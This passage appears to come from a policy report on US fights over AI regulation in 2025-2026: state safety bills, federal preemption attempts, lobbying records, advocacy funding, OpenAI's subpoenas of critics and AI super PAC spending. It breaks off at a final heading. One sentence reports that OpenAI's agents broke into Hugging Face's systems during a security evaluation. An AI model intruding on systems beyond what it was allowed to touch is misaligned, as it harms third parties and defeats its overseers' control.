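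Neither law settles who should check whether a developer's safety plan is any good. Two other California bills introduced in 2025 addressed that question. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that certification give developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. The legal protection in SB 813 would give developers a real reason to accept inspection, but certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, since a developer would naturally choose the easiest one. Rules on auditors like those in AB 1405 are one way to address this.

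### From the defence bill to an executive order

Republican leaders made a second attempt in November 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill so that opponents would have to vote against soldiers' pay to stop it. House majority leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana supported the plan. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida, Spencer Cox of Utah and Sanders of Arkansas objected, and the leaders left the language out in early December.

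Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the federal broadband money left over once a state has paid for its networks.

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued the same week. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his replies to each of the administration's later steps. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the proposal, while Butler's group called it "light on protection". On 1 July the Federal Trade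 Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where they conflict with it. Butler's group replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so a judge would still have to accept the commission's argument.

### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

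The administration got results in two states without a court ruling or an act of Congress. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new law relies on notices to the people affected, and Butler's group said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Colorado had already postponed the original law once, and Polis had expressed doubts about it on the day he signed it. He might well have wanted a weaker law even without the lawsuits.

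Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked for Google, proposed HB 286, which resembled California's SB 53 and added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A White House letter costs nothing and doesn't appear in lobbying reports, but this one seems to have done more to stop the bill than an advertising campaign could have.

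On 23 June, Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting state senator, Dan McCay. Many things besides AI can affect a primary, but the result at least shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) testified in March 2026 against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, arguing that it would contribute to a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

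### Audits in exchange for preemption

The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws had offered opponents no concessions. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

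House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that the industry would "weaponize" it in court to strike down state measures. The worry is reasonable, because a company can argue that almost any rule about how people use a model also affects how the company has to build it.

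On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 53 and Fiefia's bill also use. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. No state has given itself powers as strong as those the bill would give the commerce secretary, who could suspend a company's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

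In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their ordinary laws, their rules for companies that merely use AI, and their protections for minors. The bar is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but those three areas are most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate. Courts may also have to decide whether "new" means duties that states adopt later or any duties beyond the federal ones.

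CCIA, a trade association that wants preemption, did not publicly support the bill that came closest to providing it. It was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. Its members may have thought the preemption too narrow, or the federal duties too much to accept in return.

### The companies ask for rules

By September 2026 the leading AI developers were asking for more regulation than the president would accept. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk said they agreed.

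OpenAI's position had changed, though less than the headlines suggested. In 2025 it had proposed voluntary cooperation with the government, and now it wanted compulsory national rules, but a company could hold either position and still want national rules to replace state laws. Anthropic had supported state laws while it waited for a federal one. WYSO describes the two companies as often at odds over regulation, though leaders of both now supported independent checks on how developers build their models.

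The companies therefore don't divide neatly into safety-minded ones and the rest. Musk endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, and xAI later sued to block Colorado's law, though a person can consistently support rules against catastrophe and oppose rules on discrimination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Nvidia sells chips to all of the AI developers and has fought mainly over where it may export them. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many small AI companies, wants a light federal law. Because their business interests differ, AI developers, chipmakers and startup investors have different laws in mind when they ask for a "national standard".

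In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was already negotiating a bill with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have created a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The government could have blocked the release of unsafe models, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, according to an aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

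The bipartisan AI safety bill was much closer to SB 1047 than to the moratorium. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it within a week. By the next day she was reporting disagreements over how far it should go. On 14 September Trump said existing law gave the government the tools it needed, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. He also ridiculed the companies for asking for regulation that would bankrupt them. Johnson told the developers that if they wanted to slow down, they should do it themselves.

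By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump wanted preemption with hardly any federal rules, many Democrats wanted federal rules without preemption, and the senators were trying to persuade both sides to accept a bill that combined preemption with federal rules.

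On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it has no effect on state laws. It gave the companies some of the oversight they had asked for without making it legally binding, and gave Trump an answer to people who wanted legislation. The companies may have been sincere in asking for binding rules, but companies that wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to submit to it would likely also have signed a voluntary accord. How they act when a binding bill reaches a vote will be better evidence of whether they want binding rules.

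### What the lobbying reports measure

AI developers reported a steep rise in federal lobbying spending. OpenAI's spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, more than four times the other two combined.

These totals cover all of each company's federal lobbying, so they are hard to compare. Nearly everything Anthropic does concerns AI, while Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy, competition and taxes. A company that spends $6 million in a quarter and lists 20 subjects, one of them AI, might have spent $5 million on AI or almost nothing. A researcher can count the full $6 million, divide it equally among the subjects and count $300,000, or record only that one more organisation lobbied on AI. These methods measure different things, and newspapers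 often report totals for "AI lobbying" without saying which one they used. Brulle's method for climate, which assigns money by the share of reports that mention the subject, would have the same problem, because by 2026 a bank or hospital chain might list AI in every report and mean only its own software.

As with the utilities in the cap-and-trade fight, a combined total would also mix money from different sides. Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 included opposition to the moratorium, while OpenAI wanted relief from state laws. Nvidia's lobbying on AI is largely about permission to sell chips to China, which has little to do with safety laws in California or New York. A combined total would also count fees to outside firms twice, because a company with its own lobbyists includes those fees in its total and the firms report them again.

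Federal lobbying reports may omit the most valuable contacts. Federal law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, which a chief executive rarely does. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump for months before the administration allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia's figures would not have to include the cost of his time. Federal reports also don't cover lobbying in Sacramento or Albany, where legislators weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

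The lobbying reports are good evidence that AI developers took federal lobbying much more seriously in 2025 than in 2024, but they don't reliably show how much anyone spent to override state laws. Reports for the last quarter of 2026, which will cover the weeks after the election, are not due until 20 January 2027.

### After the November election

The industry lost its best chance to stop state AI laws in the November 2026 election. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they take control in January. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states are likely to pass AI laws while Congress debates. Wiener won a seat in the House and wants federal safety rules with independent verification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

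In the old Congress's final weeks, lawmakers from both parties were pressing for tighter limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill, which Republican leaders had wanted to use for preemption a year earlier. Trahan rewrote the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary she released on 19 November, federal law would set only a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but allowing those that protect people more. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

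If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but another state's 30-day deadline would be overridden. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which CCIA wanted to prevent. Courts would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, a state might require reports within a day but only when someone has died, while the federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses.

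At the debate on 1 December, Schruers said that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Butler replied that Congress could provide that approach by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as long as states kept control over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He rejected even a temporary freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

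The new majorities can't easily impose their own version. Even if all 56 Democratic senators vote together, they need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto would take 11 more senators and at least 31 more House members than the party has won so far. Unless Trump changes his mind, Congress is unlikely to pass either strict national rules or a broad override of state laws before 2029, and companies will have to deal with the states until then.

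## Think tanks and advocacy groups in the AI dispute, 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have traced the funding of AI policy groups the way Brulle's team traced the climate countermovement's. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found little academic research on how AI companies influence regulation and noted that advocacy groups had done most of the existing work. Available records suggest that the opposition to AI regulation has part of a network like the climate countermovement's. Several think tanks that fought limits on carbon emissions now oppose state AI laws, but the most prominent new group on that side, Build American AI, works mainly through advertising.

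### Build American AI

The organisers of Leading the Future launched Build American AI in October 2025 as a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, which does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. On 24 November the Leading the Future network started a $10 million campaign for a single national AI law that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Republican leaders were then trying to attach such an override to the defence bill.

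On the same day, the America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to Trump, announced a three-year, $10 million programme on AI policy and called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in the field. A single advertising campaign had about the same budget as the whole programme.

By February 2026 Build American AI claimed 500,000 "grassroots advocates" and wanted a million by the end of May. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that the group had recruited them through online petitions and digital outreach, and that they called congressional offices but did not give money. The group's advertisements asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. Someone can want America to stay ahead of China without having a view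 on whether California should require safety plans, so the number of sign-ups is poor evidence of support for preemption. The crypto industry, which used the same method, claimed to have mobilised 52 million people in 2023, or about one American adult in five.

WIRED reported in 2026 that the group also paid social media influencers. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation, and marketing agencies then offered money for videos presenting China's AI progress as a threat. The rate was $5,000 a video, according to *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* in the Russian outlet The Insider. One influencer with 1.4 million followers marked her post as an advertisement but did not at first name the sponsor. Suggested scripts had creators mention the race with China while cooking or looking after children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being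 Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, and some creators turned the offer down.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) describes a wider operation of at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on X, in which more than 80 influencers shared links that passed through the same tracking address. There is fairly good evidence that the address belongs to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers by the click, but much less evidence about who hired the firm. One post named Build American AI, but other campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or promoted Nvidia's chip sales, so the campaigns probably had several clients. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, since it is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI.

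In August 2026 Build American AI turned to data centres, which many voters had come to dislike, and announced a campaign to promote them in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group cited Texas as a model, although its governor was making companies pay for their own infrastructure. The group could evidently accept state rules if they made construction more popular.

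Build American AI had about $50 million in cash in August. Transformer found from Leading the Future's election filings that the super PAC had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025, while NOTUS appears to put the gift at $5 million. Either way, the known gifts equal between 1% and 10% of the group's August cash. The rest may include later transfers from the super PAC or gifts from companies and individuals, but election filings would show only the super PAC's transfers.

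OpenAI and Palantir both told WIRED that they had not funded the group. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, but they gave as individuals. Build American AI's tax return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027 and will not name its donors.

### Groups with known company backers

Some older groups are more open about which companies support them. The trade associations NetChoice, which often sues states over their internet laws, and the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, publish lists of their member companies. Google and Amazon have appeared on both lists, but the lists don't show how much each company pays.

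Facebook, now Meta, helped start the American Edge Project and has acknowledged funding it. This advocacy group first campaigned against antitrust bills and later warned that AI rules would help China. The Abundance Institute, a Utah charity that supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, does not have to name its donors. Neil Chilson, who leads its AI work, used to work at the Charles Koch Institute. His former job gives the charity a personal link to one of the best-known funders of climate scepticism, but is not evidence that the charity received a grant.

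### Where the climate groups stand on AI

Americans for Prosperity and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which both fought cap and trade, supported the moratorium in 2025. Scholars at the Cato Institute have also argued for light national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators and has long opposed limits on emissions, adopted a model "right to compute" law. Montana enacted a law of this kind in April 2025, with support from the Frontier Institute, a local think tank in the State Policy Network. The Montana law lets the government restrict people's lawful use of computing only if the restriction is necessary for a compelling public interest and narrowly drawn. Courts apply much the same test to limits on free speech, and many laws fail it. If a state agency ordered a company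 to stop training a model, for example, the company could argue that a milder measure would have been enough. The law also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could still override it with a strict AI law.

A think tank that opposes most regulation will usually oppose regulation of AI too, so these positions can be explained without a new source of money. But technology companies had funded some of the same groups before the AI dispute began. In 2019 Google's published list of organisations it supported included the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the State Policy Network. The list gave no amounts. Google said it did not share such groups' scepticism about climate, and it presumably supported them for their views on technology policy.

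One of the earliest advocates of the moratorium was Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a pause on new AI rules in 2024. R Street's founders had left the Heartland Institute, a climate-sceptical think tank, in 2012, after Heartland put up a billboard that likened people who believed in global warming to the Unabomber. Much of the climate countermovement later supported the moratorium, although the idea came partly from a group that had broken with that movement over climate.

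The Heritage Foundation is harder to classify. Its technology staff have campaigned for laws to protect children online, including the kind of state laws that NetChoice challenges in court. Daniel Cochrane worked at Heritage before he criticised preemption for the Institute for Family Studies. Another conservative group, the American Principles Project, also opposed the moratorium.

Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that warns about advanced AI. In 2009 he was an organiser at FreedomWorks during its campaign against cap and trade.

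The overlap is therefore strongest among libertarians and weaker among social conservatives. Both groups could oppose cap and trade as a tax and an extension of government. AI laws divide them because the laws regulate companies that many social conservatives blame for harming children and censoring the right.

### Who pays for the other side

Groups that favour AI safety laws also rely heavily on undisclosed money. Public First Action, the advocacy group in the network that Anthropic helps to fund, is a 501(c)(4) like Build American AI. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the $80 million came from Anthropic, which leaves about $60 million from other donors. In April one of the group's leaders, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, had said it had more than $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI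 influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Build American AI reported a similar amount in August, although both figures come from the groups themselves.

Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) that lobbies for AI rules. The Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of SB 1047, has a separate political arm whose donors can stay anonymous. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave more than $9 million to the charity, not the political arm, in 2022 and 2023. The foundation publishes most of its grants, including these.

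| Group | Money with a known source | How it became known | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | $0.5m or $5m from Leading the Future by end of 2025 | Election filings | Nearly all other donors |
| NetChoice and Chamber of Progress | Dues from listed companies | Their own member lists | What each company pays |
| American Edge Project | Gifts from Meta | Company's acknowledgement | Other donors |
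| Public First Action | $20m from Anthropic | Press reports | Donors of about $60m |
| Center for AI Safety | Over $9m from Open Philanthropy | Funder's grant database | Donors to its political arm |

Tax filings, which were the main source for Brulle's studies, have so far supplied little of this.

Opponents of AI safety groups attack them over their funding, as they did in the 2023 dispute over congressional fellows. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics can argue that his giving serves a financial interest as well as his beliefs. But he had funded work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed, so the investment is unlikely to explain his giving. The Trump administration also cast effective altruists as the enemy in a campaign of memes promoting AI, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*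 (Gold, 2026). Effective altruists try to direct money where they think it will do the most good, and many consider AI a grave danger.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out whether competitors were behind some of its critics. It used a lawsuit brought against it by Elon Musk, one of its founders, to subpoena documents from non-profits that had criticised it. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes how the company served two subpoenas in early August on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), one addressed to the group and one to him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them while Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode was sponsoring SB 53, a bill that California's legislature was still considering.

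OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit that supported some of his arguments. The company asked for documents on any role he had in founding Encode, and for any messages between the group, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid to take over OpenAI. Calvin replied that no such documents existed, according to *OpenAI #15*, a post on the blog thezvi that takes Encode's side.

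But the subpoena also demanded all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Calvin publicly accused the company of intimidation that October, after the bill had become law.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding in the Musk case. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. OpenAI had indeed asked Governor Newsom for another way to comply with the law, not for a veto.

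Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena. He said it demanded his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation also received a subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

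Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but not very well for the demand about SB 53. OpenAI might have hoped that Encode's lobbying files would reveal coordination with a competitor, but it could have asked for communications with competitors instead of everything about the bill. This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but the subpoenas still burdened small groups. Encode had three staff and found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin thought this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said insurers had refused to sell The Midas Project a policy because of the news coverage.

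### Company money and the experts

Companies may also influence policy through the academics who advise governments. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They found such funding for 77 professors and none for 72, and could not tell for the other 118. Their headline figure of 52% is the share with such funding among the 149 professors whose funding they could determine.

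Of the 49 professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 had company funding, 14 did not, and the funding of the other 16 was unclear. The share with company funding could therefore be from 39% to 71%, depending on the unclear cases. Abdalla and Abdalla write that a majority of AI ethics faculty, 58%, look to these companies for money, but that percentage counts only the 33 known cases.

Their figures also show that 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding, again 58%, had received company money. People who wrote about ethics were therefore no more likely to have received it than AI researchers in general. That fits an industry paying for research in its own field better than an effort to buy ethicists in particular.

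When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support for graduate study, 32 of 33 ethics professors (97%) had a tie to one of the companies. The method almost guarantees a high figure because a single internship counts as a tie, while ruling out ties requires complete information about a professor's grants, education and employment. The study did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from others, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge they can't show that the companies intended to influence anyone.

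Company funding could change a field without changing any individual's mind. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which companies support scientists whose honest work already suits them. Suppose that 50 researchers think a product is harmful, 50 think it is safe, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company's grants let the second group publish three papers each, that group will write 75% of the papers, although opinion is still evenly divided. Donors who fund think tanks that already agree with them have the same effect.

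Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their examples from social media. In one study of Facebook's benefits, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. In a joint study with academics on the 2020 election, people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after a correction for the many effects tested, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the standard used in the benefits study. The correction is good practice, so the lenient standard for benefits is the more questionable choice.

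Companies have other ways to influence policy besides funding research. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies use each method. The lead researcher, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. For readers who think Google's grants compromise professors, his fellowship raises the same question.

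Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 "mechanisms". Their results depended greatly on how they chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they drew from a set that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Some mechanisms, such as "playing victim", are ways of arguing, so a company can add to the count just by complaining about a law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

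The largest of the recent studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found less sign of industry dominance, at least in public comments. It analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Companies cited less evidence than other commenters, which counts against the theory that they overwhelm regulators with technical information nobody else can match. In comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also relied more on legal sources than individual companies did, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

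The study counted citations without judging their quality and put all businesses, from small software companies to OpenAI, in one category. Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisations' work. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Many of the requests had not yet led to a rule, so the study could not test whether the cited evidence changed any agency's decision.

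## AI money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs must name their donors, so election spending is the best public record of who is paying for each side of the AI dispute. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of this money came from two rival networks: Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, and Public First, which wants stricter ones. Leading the Future's founders followed the cryptocurrency industry's example from 2024.

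### Fairshake's example

Cryptocurrency companies fund Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raised a very large sum, attacked candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and supported allies and potential allies in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million on his race, and he lost.

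The method is supposed to work mainly on legislators the super PAC never attacks. Suppose a super PAC has $100 million and spends $10 million on each opponent. It can attack only ten of the 535 members of Congress, but the others don't know who will be next, so many have a reason to be careful. The threat depends on unspent money, which helps explain why such groups like to publicise their bank balances.

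Brown's defeat in 2024 was weaker evidence for the method than it looked. He lost by less than four points while Trump carried Ohio by about 11, so Brown did much better than his party. He ran again in 2026 and won, partly by appealing to voters' unease about data centres, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Fairshake was still the largest corporate-backed super PAC in 2026, spending $166 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

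### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had been Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist.

The network claims to have raised much more than its main committee's filings show. HR NEWS (2026) reports that the network claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, while the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. By April 2026 the claim had risen to $140 million, according to Axios. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), which examined federal records, reports that the main committee had received only $75.98 million by 14 October.

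Some of the difference may be pledges, since the Bloomberg report describes the $140 million as "committed". Some may have gone directly to other parts of the network, such as its advocacy group, Build American AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies and their leading investors and executives gave over $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-money groups. That is about the sum of the network's $140 million and Anthropic's $40 million for the other side, so it may include some pledges too.

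About 99% of the $75.98 million that reached the main committee came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Smaller donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000.

The committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, $25 million in the first three months of 2026, and only about $0.7 million in the next six and a half months. It had nearly stopped raising new money before its best-known contest, the New York primary in June.

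The main committee funds other committees and doesn't itself buy advertisements for or against candidates. By mid-October it had transferred $47 million, mainly to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge also found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

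Separate committees let one network address voters who dislike each other's parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One of the network's advertisements praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for resisting Trump's MAGA movement, while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI directly, and *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that an earlier advertisement for Gober didn't either. Public First's advertisements were just as generic. One quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Wins by candidates who had this kind of help were therefore very weak evidence of what voters thought about AI regulation.

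In the autumn of 2026 a newer super PAC, Building the Future, joined the network's side. It promotes data centres and has close links to Leading the Future. Its main contest was the Senate race in South Carolina.

### Meta and the state races

Meta set up its own committees instead of relying on Leading the Future. In 2025 it started one for California, abbreviated META, and another called the American Technology Excellence Project. Gold reported that the second was bipartisan and aimed partly to counter state regulation of AI. Meta had a practical reason to concentrate on the states, which were passing laws it disliked while Congress did very little.

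The $79 million covers only House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that super PACs on both sides were also active in state races. Leading the Future had given $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, and its network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor. Donalds won, but he had publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. A governor can sign or veto state AI laws, so the spending was a costly mistake if the donors expected his support on that issue.

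### Public First and the Guardrails Alliance

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future was founded. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, oversees three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties.

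Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the company's share at half of the $80 million the group had raised, so about $40 million came from donors the group does not have to name.

Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend the company's donation on elections. This keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaigns, but the donation still frees up other donors' money for them. If the group has $40 million from Anthropic and $40 million from others, it can pay for lobbying and policy work with Anthropic's half and give the other half to super PACs. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to pay for both out of the other donors' $40 million.

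Some people at Anthropic also gave directly. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The PAC passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which also got nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the same three months. Most of Jobs and Democracy's new money therefore can't be traced to named donors.

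The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, also favours AI regulation. Democratic organisers founded it, and technology workers finance it. It launched in June 2026 and had nearly $400,000 at the end of that month. It wants strong safety rules and worker protections, and opposes what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.

### The New York primary

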